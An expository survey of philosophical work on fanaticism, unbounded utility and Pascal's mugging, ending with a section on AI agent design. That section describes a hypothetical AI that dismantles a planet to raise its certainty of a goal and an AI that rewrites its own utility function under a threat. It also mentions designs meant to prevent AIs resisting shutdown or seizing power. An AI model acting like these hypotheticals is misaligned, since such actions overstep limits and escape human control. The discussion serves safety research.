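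A person who cares only about their own village can still be uncertain how well it will fare. If that uncertainty has a scale of 1,000 lives, the threshold for giving up one sure life is about one in 1,000 rather than one in a billion. Tarsney points out that even one's own future welfare is very uncertain compared with the stakes of most everyday choices, so the effect does not disappear. It also remains for people who value keeping promises or helping friends, provided these considerations simply add to the total and do not have astronomical weight. Still, partial concern leaves people much freer to refuse long shots.

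Averageism causes a different problem because it makes the value of adding a happy person depend on everyone else. An agent therefore cannot treat that value as a fixed amount to add to the background, and the formulas above do not apply.

People who care about the difference they make, rather than about how good the world is overall, can reject the argument at an earlier step. They have no background to add, so a donor who wants to be sure of helping someone can choose the bednets without violating dominance. The case of Methuselah's box does not refute this position, because the years in the box are Methuselah's own. Tarsney replies that for a utilitarian it makes no difference whose welfare is at stake. This is a good reply to utilitarians, but it gives others no reason to think about distant strangers when deciding whether to save someone nearby.

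Even an impartial utilitarian faces Bostrom's problem of infinite worlds. Tarsney assumes that the correct theory of value can compare infinite worlds, but acknowledges that philosophers have not agreed on such a theory. Whether his thresholds hold depends on which theory is correct.

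## Gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes

Most arguments for fanaticism concern gambles with a few possible results. When a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, each finite, some of the principles behind those arguments contradict one another. Opponents of fanaticism suspect that the principles were mistaken all along. Defenders reply that a principle can be right about ordinary gambles even if it fails for gambles like these.

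### A gamble better than all its prizes

Suppose a ticket in a St. Petersburg game saves 2ⁿ people if a coin first lands heads on flip n. An agent that maximizes the expected number of lives saved prefers a ticket to saving any finite number of people for certain, even though every ticket saves a finite number. If its ticket turns out to save 1,024 people, the agent will trade that result for a new ticket, which has only a 1 in 512 chance of saving at least as many. It will make this trade even if there is a fee, and it can foresee all this before the first flip.

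Fanatics who do not maximize expected value face similar gambles:

1. Start with any good prize, V₁. By fanaticism, there is a prize V₂ such that a 1/4 chance of V₂ is better than V₁ for certain. There is also a V₃ such that a 1/8 chance of V₃ is better than V₂ for certain, and so on.
2. Flip a coin until it lands heads, and pay V₁ if that happens on the first flip, V₂ if it happens on the second, and so on.
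3. This gamble stochastically dominates a 1/4 chance of V₂ with nothing otherwise, so it is better than V₁. It is better than V₂, V₃ and every later prize for the same reason.

Kosonen and Tarsney both describe money pumps that exploit this preference. In a simplified version of Tarsney's, the agent chooses between two tickets that depend on the same blue coin.

| First heads on flip | Ticket A | Ticket B |
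|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 lives | 8 lives |
| 2 | 8 lives | 16 lives |
| 3 | 16 lives | 32 lives |

The table continues in the same way, with B always saving twice as many people as A. But if the agent chooses B, a trader will let it see the result and then offer to exchange that result for a standard ticket, which saves 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on a green coin. The agent knows it will accept, however many people B would save. Choosing B therefore amounts to choosing the standard ticket, which is worse than A. So the agent chooses A, and is certain to save half as many people as it would have by choosing B and refusing the trade.

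A fanatic could avoid this by resolving to keep B's winnings and sticking to the plan. Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan can change what an agent rationally prefers now. He thinks the fanatic would do better to accept the loss and say that rationality cannot always protect people when there are infinitely many possibilities. That reply is consistent, but the agent in the example makes no mistake about the facts and still does worse in every possible case.

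### What the agent would pay not to know

The problem arises even without a trader who sets a trap. Suppose the agent owns a standard ticket plus one extra life, and can exchange both for another standard ticket. It prefers to keep what it has. But if it learns what its ticket yields, it will make the exchange, so it would give something up to avoid finding out.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) connects such behavior to violations of two principles. The Countable Sure Thing Principle extends a familiar rule to questions with infinitely many possible answers: if one option is better than another given each answer, it is better overall. Under Countable Independence, replacing each possible result of a gamble with something better must improve the gamble, even if there are infinitely many results. If every prize in the St. Petersburg game is replaced with a ticket for a new St.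 Petersburg game, the agent considers each replacement an improvement, so by Countable Independence the new gamble must be better than the original. But both gambles offer exactly the same chances of the same final prizes, so the original would have to be better than itself.

Fanatics can keep the versions of these principles that cover finitely many possibilities and reject the rest. Russell objects that this seems unprincipled, because the arguments for the finite and infinite versions are so similar. One argument concerns the value of information. Besides taking or declining a gamble, someone might have the option to take it only if further facts show that taking it is good. It is hard to see how deciding with more information could be worse, and whether the possible facts are finite or infinite in number seems irrelevant.

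Yet the finite sure-thing principle can also support fanaticism. Russell proves that it implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with stochastic dominance, Wilkinson's Background Independence and some assumptions about which outcomes can be compared or can make up for others. Roughly, the proof works like this:

1. To avoid fanaticism about gains, an agent must be risk-averse somewhere. Say it prefers one sure life to an even chance of zero or two.
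2. By Background Independence, the preference survives when every outcome gets worse by the same amount. So the agent also prefers zero for certain to an even chance of −1 or 1, and −1 for certain to an even chance of −2 or 0.
3. Its utility function therefore keeps bending as outcomes get worse, and falls without limit. That makes the agent fanatical about losses.

An opponent of fanaticism can reject Background Independence, which means accepting that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians matters to today's choices. Alternatively, they can deny that a gain in one part of the world can always make up for a loss in another. Russell's example adds two bounded utility functions, one for nearby value and one for distant value. The sum satisfies the infinite sure-thing principle and Separability, and avoids fanaticism. But once the utility from a distant galaxy is close enough to its upper bound,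 no number of additional happy lives there can compensate for a large loss here. Russell does not know which of these views is right, and thinks all of them are strange.

### The same chances for everyone, but a worse world

The argument from Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances, runs into a contradiction of its own. Tarsney derives it from Anteriority together with three other principles:

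- **Superdominance.** One prospect is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better than all of the other's.
- **Positive Additions.** Adding enough people with good lives can make any outcome better than any other.
- **Negative Additions.** Adding enough people with bad lives can make any outcome worse than any other.

In this example, a good life counts as +1 and a bad life as −1. The first group has one person, and each later group is twice as large as the one before. A dash means the group does not exist.

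| State | Probability | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +1 | – | – | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | +2 | – | +1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −1 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The pattern continues forever, and the total is +1 in every state. Swapping the good and bad lives changes every plus to a minus and vice versa. The total is then −1 in every state, so the new prospect is worse by Superdominance. But the swap doesn't change anyone's chances. In both prospects, the person in Group 1 has an even chance of a good or a bad life, and each person in Group 2 has a 1/4 chance of a good life, a 1/4 chance of a bad life and a 1/2 chance of never existing. The two prospects are therefore equally good by Anteriority.

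Tarsney gives up Anteriority. The argument for fanaticism uses the principle only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, so a defender can restrict it to those. Tarsney replies that the reason for believing the principle, that only individuals' prospects matter, applies to infinite cases too, so anyone who restricts the principle has abandoned that reason. Kowalczyk's argument about the two islands faces a similar difficulty.

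But the defender has a better answer than Tarsney allows. Each person's expected welfare in the example is zero, so adding the table person by person gives zero, while adding it state by state gives +1. Changing the order of addition can change an infinite sum but never a finite one. This gives the defender a reason, independent of wanting fanaticism to be true, to trust Anteriority in finite cases, but it doesn't explain how to evaluate the infinite ones.

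### How anti-fanatics end up in a circle

The main difficulty for opponents of fanaticism arises even when gambles have only finitely many possible outcomes. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney shows that in such cases general anti-fanaticism, the view that some sure improvement is always preferable to a small enough shift in probability, leads to circular preferences.

Suppose a shift of 25% counts as small enough. Nobody would choose such a high threshold, but it keeps the table short. The unit is one improvement, such as a thousand lives saved.

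| Prospect | State 1 (25%) | State 2 (25%) | State 3 (25%) | State 4 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

P₀ and P₁ can both be reached from a gamble with a 75% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 0. Changing the 0 to a 5 gives P₀, while adding one improvement to every outcome gives P₁. The general anti-fanatic therefore prefers P₁ to P₀. By the same reasoning, it prefers P₂ to P₁, P₃ to P₂ and P₄ to P₃. But P₀ guarantees 5 and P₄ guarantees only 4, so it also prefers P₀ to P₄. With a threshold of one in a million, the same kind of cycle takes a million steps.

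The proof assumes that there is no best possible outcome, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences do not run in a circle. Tarsney thinks the last assumption is the easiest to deny. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest circle can have 10¹⁵ steps, so it would be hard to exploit. Quantile discounting is one theory that accepts the circles. It compares prospects percentile by percentile and favors the one that does better at nearly all of them. In the table, each prospect after P₀ beats the one before it at 75% of percentiles.

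Another option is to stop counting improvements beyond some point. If every world at least as good as one with a trillion long, happy lives has the same utility, a large enough improvement reaches the maximum, and an agent then has nothing to gain by gambling. But an agent with these utilities would not care whether a trillion people or two trillion flourished, even if it could choose either for certain, which Tarsney finds implausible.

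The result is a serious problem for anyone who rejects every sacrifice made for a tiny change in probability. It does not refute the narrower claim that some sure good is better than a tiny chance of any prize. An ordinary bounded utility function satisfies that claim without producing cyclic preferences.

### Christiano's forum posts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought the arguments about gambles with infinitely many outcomes to LessWrong in February 2022 with *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. The first result concerns an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. It does not assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive.

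A lottery with simple numbers shows how the contradiction arises. It pays 0 with probability 1/3, 1 with probability 1/3, 3 with probability 1/6, 9 with probability 1/12, and so on, with each prize three times the last and half as likely. Now make these changes:

- Replace 0 with 1.
- Replace 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3.
- Replace 3 with an even chance of 0 or 9, and treat every later prize the same way.

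An agent that maximizes expected value considers each change an improvement. Yet every outcome has the same probability as before, including the 1/3 chances of winning 0 and of winning 1. The changed lottery is therefore the same as the original, so if improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, the lottery is better than itself.

Christiano's second result allows unlimited losses as well as unlimited gains. Suppose a lottery pays +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative expected value. If we instead leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome and every pair have a positive expected value. The lottery therefore consists entirely of bad gambles or entirely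 of good ones, depending on how we divide it.

Christiano thought that rejecting unbounded utility was by far the easiest way out. For people committed to unbounded utility, he suggested the more drastic step of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. The philosophers mostly looked for a principle about preferences to restrict. Christiano later added to his post that he had become more sympathetic to giving up the principle that improving every part improves the whole.

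The philosophers had the main ideas before Christiano. Russell and Isaacs's draft dates from April 2020, and Beckstead and Thomas circulated their paper that September. Christiano wrote that he assumed the result was already in the philosophical literature but had not found it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the St. Petersburg paradox. He later added that his argument was "extremely similar" to Beckstead and Thomas's. They derived their contradiction from recklessness and transitivity, while he started from the idea that a big enough increase in a prize makes up for a loss of probability. When a reader pointed him to Russell and Isaacs's paper, Christiano said it seemed better than his own post. Tarsney's 2023 paper cites Russell and Isaacs on these problems but not Christiano, which is reasonable given the dates.

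Forum members also had an older result with a similar implication. In 2007, de Blanc showed that unbounded utility prevents an ideal reasoner's expected utilities from converging. His theorem depends on what the reasoner believes, whereas Christiano's results apply to preferences over any lotteries, including ones the agent never expects to face.

### Attempts to keep unbounded utility

Several writers have tried to defend unbounded utility. In his dissertation, *Unbounded Utility* (2023), Goodsell credits Russell with sparking his interest in the subject. His article *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. According to Tarsney, Goodsell's theory keeps many of the central principles of expected utility theory but gives up Countable Independence. A fanatic has most reason to drop this assumption, because without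 it, exchanging prizes for new tickets no longer makes a gamble better than itself.

Principles of symmetry can even give exact values to some gambles whose expected value is undefined. Take a version of the St. Petersburg game that loses 2, wins 4, loses 8, wins 16 and so on. Its expected value is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which never settles. But if the first flip lands tails, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. Call the game's value v. Then

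v = ½(−2) + ½(−2v) = −1 − v,

so v is −½. The same method fails for the ordinary game, in which tails on the first flip leaves the player with a game that has doubled prizes. That gives v = ½(2) + ½(2v) = 1 + v, which no finite number satisfies.

*Evaluating the Infinite*, a 2025 paper, attempts to assign infinite values to such gambles. One method uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. A game limited to N flips is worth N, so the unlimited game might be worth an infinite number ω. Doubling the prizes would make it worth 2ω, and a half chance of playing would be worth ω/2. These values distinguish playing the game from a half chance of playing it, although both have infinite expected value in the usual sense.

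However, ω does not satisfy v = 1 + v either. The calculation is consistent only if the game that remains after the first flip counts as one flip shorter than a new game with the same odds and prizes, and therefore as slightly less valuable. The value of a gamble would then depend on which coin flips determine the result, which Russell considers untenable. Russell and Isaacs also argue that people with these preferences cannot give the St. Petersburg gamble a value that any kind of outcome could have, and that the problem does not come from infinite utilities as such.

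### Whether impossible gambles matter

Nobody can run a real St. Petersburg game, because nobody could pay all the prizes. A fanatic might therefore say that a theory of choice needs to work only for gambles that people can face. The LessWrong proposal *utility need not be bounded* instead argues that the problem lies in how the standard axioms handle infinite games. It revises Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice so that they permit unbounded utility and the St. Petersburg arguments no longer apply.

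The first defense works against a casino, but a person can consider infinitely many outcomes possible without anyone offering a game. Russell points out that there are infinitely many live possibilities for what the universe is like, and that humanity might flourish for a very long time. Under the cosmological prior that Tarsney considers, the universe is certain to be finite, but its expected size is infinite. If a project's payoff grows in proportion to the size of the universe, the project is a St. Petersburg gamble.

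Even a small credence in such gambles causes problems for expected value reasoning. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that the future contains a prize with infinite expected value, whatever the donor does. Buying bednets and burning the money then both have infinite expected value. The donor can still prefer the bednets by comparing the options state by state, since the bednets save one more person in every state. But if burning the money would make the gamble even slightly more likely, its advantage in expected value is infinite, and no finite number of lives saved can outweigh it. The concern with large finite prizes then becomes the obsession with infinite ones that Bostrom described.

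One way to prevent this is to allow only beliefs that involve finitely many outcomes. Christiano asks what unbounded utility would then mean, since one of the outcomes the agent considers possible would be the best. One possible answer is that a person could face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. But Christiano gives the example of parents raising a child who could face any of these decisions. The parents influence how the child will act in all of them, so they already face infinitely many possible outcomes.

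The fanatic's remaining option is to require probabilities to fall fast enough as payoffs grow to keep every expected value finite, as Yudkowsky's combined penalties were meant to do. This would make the infinite gambles irrelevant in practice, but it would also rule out beliefs about the size of the universe that are consistent with the evidence.

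## What the academic version gained and lost

Requiring probabilities to fall as payoffs grow locates the fault in the agent's beliefs, where Yudkowsky looked for it in 2007. Most journal papers on fanaticism instead take the agent's probabilities as given and examine how the agent should use them. This made the problem precise enough for proofs, but forum users had also asked where the probabilities should come from, a question the academic work covers much less.

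### Three versions of the problem

| | Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) | Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) | Wilkinson's definition (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | A formal rule, the Solomonoff prior | Pascal's own estimate | Given in advance |
| Adversary | A stranger who makes a threat | A stranger who makes an offer | None |
| Agent | A machine that calculates its probabilities | A person | Anyone comparing two prospects |
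| Stake | The lives of 3↑↑↑↑3 other people | 10¹⁸ happy days for Pascal | Any finite amount of value |
| Expected utility | Assumed | Assumed, with no upper limit | Not assumed |

Someone can answer the question in the last column without answering the original one, and vice versa. Suppose a donor ranks gambles by expected value, but gives any offer to save N lives a 1 in N² chance of being honest. The offer is worth N/N², or 1/N of a life. This donor is a fanatic, because they would give up a sure life for a lottery with known odds and a big enough prize. Yet they would never give up a sure life for a mugger's promise, which is worth less to them the more lives it offers to save.

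An opponent of fanaticism can also end up handing over the wallet. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal has the bounded utility function x/(x + 10²⁰), where x is the number of happy days he gains. His wallet, worth one day, has a utility of about 10⁻²⁰. The 10¹⁸ days on offer have a utility of about 0.01, and Pascal thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering them. Accepting therefore has an expected utility of about 10⁻¹⁸, roughly a hundred times the utility of the wallet.

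There is still a good case that the academic papers addressed the forums' problem. If rationality puts a low enough limit on the weight of small probabilities, a machine that respects the limit is safe from Pascal's mugging whatever its prior, so nobody needs to find the right one. De Blanc's theorem was also a reason to look at utilities and decision rules instead of adjusting the prior.

But this helps only if fanaticism is false, and philosophers have not agreed that it is. If it is true, whether to pay depends on the exact probability that the mugger is honest. Wilkinson's definition does not specify that probability, so Yudkowsky's machine would still have to calculate it.

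### What became provable

The proofs depend on taking probabilities as given. In the devil's series of trades, each ticket offers a stated chance of an enormous prize. A reasoner whose probabilities had to shrink as prizes grew would not believe the stated chances on most of those tickets, so the argument would have little bearing on the offers that reasoner expects to face.

In 2007, a commenter could recommend a ceiling on utility without knowing its drawbacks. Wilkinson later used proofs to identify the exact drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism, Russell did the same for accepting it, and Tarsney for the most general form of anti-fanaticism. None of these proofs depends on the assumption that people maximize expected value, so rejecting that rule does not avoid the drawbacks.

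Journal papers also separated questions about value from questions about choice, which forum writers often mixed. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from September 2015, objected to bounded utility with an example in which a powerful being offers two buttons. One cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer, and the other cures 1,000,000 and pays a dollar. The commenter thought that an agent near its upper bound of utility would assign almost no value to the additional cure and would take the dollar.

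Another commenter replied that the agent should first value the outcomes without limit, at perhaps 10 million units per life and one unit per dollar, and then compress those values onto a finite scale. Compression preserves their order, so the agent still cures the extra patient, and only its choices between gambles change. Tarsney and others build this distinction between value and utility into their definitions.

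### Ceilings and cutoffs

Bounded utility and ignoring small chances are the two forum replies that did best in the journals. A commenter in the 2015 thread sketched one way to bound utility. Rate each person's happiness at each moment from −1 to 1, choose a tiny number h, and set

U = (1/h) × tanh(sum of atanh(h × happiness)).

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1, and atanh is its inverse. If h is 10⁻¹⁰, one perfectly happy moment has a utility of 1 and a billion of them have a utility of about 997 million, so the agent adds them up almost normally. But the utility of even 3↑↑↑↑3 such moments cannot exceed 10 billion. The commenter called the formula an "ad hoc trick" and did not recommend it as anyone's real values. Philosophers proved results about bounded functions in general, which are more useful because a defender of bounded utility can always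 replace one formula with another.

The post suggested ignoring a probability if a person who took every available deal with that probability should expect less than one success in a lifetime. For example, a person who every second for 60 years accepted a deal offering a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 0.999999999998.

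The author admitted that this rule would mean not wearing seatbelts, and commenters soon found other problems:

- If unhealthy food raises the risk of a million different diseases by one in a million each, a person who considers each disease separately will ignore them all. Someone who considers the risk of getting any disease will not.
- A person with an 80-year life would ignore a disaster that strikes every 80.01 years but devote everything to preventing one that strikes every 79.99 years.
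- In an "inverse lottery", 10,000 people each take a ticket. All but one receive $1, and the unlucky one pays $20,000. If people ignore a 1-in-10,000 chance, the organizer makes about $10,000.

The disease example is an early version of the difficulty with grouping outcomes that Kosonen and others later worked out in detail. Tail discounting largely avoids this difficulty, and nothing in the comment thread is close to tail discounting. The academic version of each of these replies is clearly better.

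### Probabilities that shrink as prizes grow

Some philosophers at first looked for the fault in Pascal's probabilities. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, discusses a reply to Bostrom by Peter Baumann, who argued that Pascal's confidence should fall as the promised reward rises. The post rejects this argument because the same magic would produce a reward of any size.

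Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to settle on a probability before naming the reward. A commenter made a good reply: Pascal's first estimate covered many possible promises, so he has to revise it when he hears which one the mugger is making. Suppose Pascal gives a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. If the mugger then promises only to do an easy card trick, Pascal should think it quite likely that he will deliver, perhaps 80%. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ happy days instead, Pascal should lower his first estimate a great deal.

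Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal try this defense. He sets the chance of receiving x days of bliss at

1 / [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)].

A promise of x days is then worth less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. Pascal also guesses there is a 1/2ⁿ chance that the mugger will promise n days, which makes the whole deal worth a few billionths of a day.

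The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he promises n days, 2ⁿ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. That cancels the 1/2ⁿ, and each term in the sum becomes n / [10⁶ × (n + 1,000)]. The terms approach one millionth instead of shrinking to zero, so their sum is infinite. Pascal puts the odds of this story being true at one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. He can make the sum finite again by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula, but he would be changing his beliefs only to keep his wallet, which Hiller and Hasan regard as ad hoc.

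The criticism is fair to their Pascal but less fair to Hanson, who justified the leverage penalty by counting people. Bostrom changed the stake from other people's lives to happy days for Pascal himself, which left no other people to count and so removed the basis of Hanson's argument. Most of the later cases are about charities and future generations, where the argument could apply again, so its absence from the main papers is a gap.

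*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains about this gap, noting that writers usually call such priors "dogmatic" and move on. It compares the priors to Occam's razor, which people need in order to learn anything but cannot justify from experience without circularity. The post also points out that a leverage penalty need not exclude ordinary long shots. In a close election with N voters, one vote has roughly a 1 in N chance of changing a result that affects N people, so voting can still be worthwhile.

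The usual objection is that people should form beliefs before making decisions, rather than choose beliefs for the decisions they lead to. The comparison with Occam's razor weakens this objection without removing it. A commenter observed that many other assumptions would also let people learn from experience, so usefulness is not enough to single out one of them. The author also accepts that the proposal doesn't help an agent that knows the probabilities for certain, which is the case academic decision theorists study.

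By contrast, specialists elsewhere continued to work on complexity-based probabilities. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, the theoretical agent based on Solomonoff's prior, to a much wider class of utility functions. They require these functions to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference. Because their agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous function on its histories is bounded. The framework therefore excludes the unbounded functions that cause the problem in de Blanc's theorem.

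*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concerns a more basic problem. No machine can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so a real one would need an approximation, and two acceptable approximations may never converge, however much evidence they share. Any computable prior also gives zero probability to some computable sequence of events. De Blanc's theorem assumes that no computable hypothesis has zero probability, so it does not directly apply to a machine anyone could build. Whether a mugger could exploit such a machine would depend on its approximation. Ethicists can reasonably leave this to people who study induction and AI, but as a result neither group has fully answered Yudkowsky's original question.

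### Muggers who might do the opposite

The idea that refusing is as likely to bring the reward as paying faded for a while, then returned. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine that if he refuses the offer, one of the mugger's friends might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he refused. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. They argue that the mugger draws attention to one remote possibility and away from equally remote ones that favor refusing. Once Pascal considers both, he has no reason to think that paying is better.

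They also argue that the offer is evidence against its own truth, since someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would probably have no use for Pascal's wallet. If so, hearing the offer should not make Pascal more confident that it is genuine.

This is a plausible solution to Bostrom's 2009 problem but not to Yudkowsky's 2007 one, because it leaves less room for error as the prize grows. In Bostrom's version, paying costs one day and has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of bringing 10¹⁸ days. Pascal should refuse if the chance of getting the same reward after refusing is at least 99% as large. If the prize is 10³⁰ days, the two chances must agree to within one part in 10¹⁴. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, there is almost no room for error, as Yudkowsky had told the first commenters. A person with vague opinions can still say that nothing favors either side, but a machine that calculates its probabilities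 usually cannot.

Balfour considers the same reply in a more realistic setting. The mugger warns Pascal not to drive to a shop near an important diplomatic building, because he might hit an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an opposite story, in which the other shop's bright orange branding makes politicians rash. The mugger answers that two stories can both be possible without being equally likely, and that the smallest difference in likelihood matters when humanity's future is at stake. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks cancel out. Decision theory cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the evidence for particular risks.

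### Threats and limited computing power

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's makes an offer. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* treats this difference as decisive, because a person can deal with threats by committing in advance to ignore them, but that policy gives no reason to refuse a generous offer. By 2022, the definition of the problem no longer included a mugger.

Philosophers had good reason to drop the mugger, since people can imagine the same stakes without him. As a commenter on the 2010 post put it, if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory". Journal articles still discuss exploitation in the form of money pumps, which test a theory better than the mugger does because the trader keeps every promise and the victim knows exactly what is happening.

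Strategic threats remain a separate problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) retains both the mugger and the AI. The mugger threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI, which wants paperclips, hands over some resources. The AI might change its own utility function so that it no longer gains by giving in. Whether that is wise depends on how other agents would respond, a question that theories comparing only prospects are not designed to answer.

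The forums had also discussed limits on computation in two ways. The first was Yudkowsky's idea of penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computing power, which he had given up himself and which philosophers had little reason to revive. The second concerned the reasoner's own limits. Yudkowsky's answer in *Pascal's Muggle* depends on nobody being able to work out everything their beliefs imply, so it doesn't work in a theory about a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

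Tarsney's 2026 book presents such a theory. He asks what rationality requires of an agent that has no cognitive limitations and knows every relevant moral fact. He also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, which he acknowledges is a significant assumption. He lists topics he leaves out, including infinite value, absolute moral rules, moral uncertainty and the precautionary principle, but the list doesn't include how an agent should arrive at its probabilities.

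This idealization makes sense for asking whether fanaticism is true, since limited agents can try to approximate what an ideal agent would do. It is less helpful for designing a reasoner that will make mistakes, because the best policy for a fallible agent can differ from an ideal agent's. Some academic work allows for imprecision. Kowalczyk's two-islands argument uses a range of probabilities, and Wyeth and Hutter explore treating part of an agent's uncertainty as total ignorance.

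### Whether academics wanted striking claims

Sempere suggested in 2022 that Tarsney's attempt to replace expected value with stochastic dominance might reflect "academic incentives to produce more eye-popping claims". He would have preferred smaller improvements, though he also called the paper a great introduction to the subject. He gives an example of the kind of improvement he had in mind:

| Probability | Option A | Option B |
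|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 8 |

The table continues forever, with B yielding twice as much as A in every row after the first. B does not dominate, because A is more likely to yield at least 100. Sempere still prefers B, and a row-by-row calculation supports him. A leads by 49 in expectation after the first row, but B gains half a unit on A in each later row, so B draws level after 98 more rows and its lead grows from there.

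The charge is unconvincing as a description of the whole literature, because Russell declines to take a side, and so do Beckstead and Thomas. It is somewhat plausible for titles such as *In Defense of Fanaticism*.

### What "Pascal's mugging" came to mean

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticized in 2015 a "bastardized version" of Pascal's mugging, in which people used the name for any argument that combined a low probability with huge stakes. The paper would reserve the name for cases in which the probability makes no difference, because someone can always name a payoff large enough to outweigh it.

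Usage is still unsettled. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal's Mugging* argues against the broad sense of the term, on the grounds that arguments for working on some high-stakes causes are not fundamentally different from ordinary arguments for voting. The forum has a separate page on fanaticism, which defines it roughly as academics do and refers readers to the one on the mugging.

Academics have also contributed to the broader usage. Balfour's mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint of beer, because the brewery also makes vaccines and needs £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance that a deadly plague is coming at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint would then make the difference at one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if Pascal is 99% sure that humanity will die out early anyway,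 the expected gain is still about a tenth of a life.

Pascal can argue with this mugger in ways that would not work on Yudkowsky's. The number of future lives comes from an estimate of how many people the Earth can support, so the mugger cannot raise it whenever Pascal objects, as Yudkowsky's mugger could. If Pascal found out that the brewery was a million times less likely to make vaccines than he had thought, the pint would be worth less than a millionth of a life and he could keep his £2.

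## Effects on proposals for designing AI agents

Yudkowsky originally worried about a machine that let tiny probabilities of vast gains or losses determine everything it did. Researchers have since proposed several designs that would limit this behavior, though most were developed for other reasons, such as stopping an AI from resisting shutdown or seizing power.

### The institute's lists of open problems

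The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was the obvious place for the mugging to become a research topic. A commenter on the draft list *Open problems related to the singularity draft 1* asked, "What about The Lifespan Dilemma and Pascal's Mugging?" In the Lifespan Dilemma, which Yudkowsky posted in 2009, a powerful being keeps offering someone a vastly longer life in return for a slightly lower chance of getting it, much as the devil does in Beckstead and Thomas's example. The question suggests that the draft had left out both puzzles.

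*Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ* proposed nine open problems for a guide to designing safe AI. One was how an AI with infinite computing power should choose an ideal prior. The list did not include the mugging, but this question is the general problem behind Yudkowsky's post, since any good answer would determine how probable the mugger's story is.

Yudkowsky still called the mugging an open problem in *Pascal's Muggle* in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that October, he said he needed to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. MIRI's later technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has headings for topics including realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and value specification, but none for Pascal's mugging or small probabilities.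 The mugging seems to have mattered more to Yudkowsky and his readers than it ever did in MIRI's formal plans.

### A ceiling on utility

The simplest way to protect a machine from the mugger is to give it a bounded utility function. A promise with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ can then add at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the machine's whole range of utility to an action's expected utility. The link between this proposal and the mugging is well documented, because de Blanc, who suggested a bound after proving his theorem, had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006.

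But an agent with a bounded utility function can still take extreme actions. Suppose that an AI's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes a million paperclips and is 99.9999% sure that it has counted them correctly. By dismantling a planet to build better sensors, it could become 99.99999% sure. This raises its expected utility by only 0.0000009, but it has no other use for the planet, so it goes ahead. Bostrom made much the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

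This agent can also be mugged. A stranger tells it that the count is wrong and offers to correct it for five dollars. Even if the agent sees only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is right and will help, it should pay unless the same money would buy more certainty elsewhere. Once the agent is close to its ceiling, it can only improve tiny probabilities. Shulman's cheesecake maximizer, which became obsessed with the possibility that the universe was almost empty, had a similar problem.

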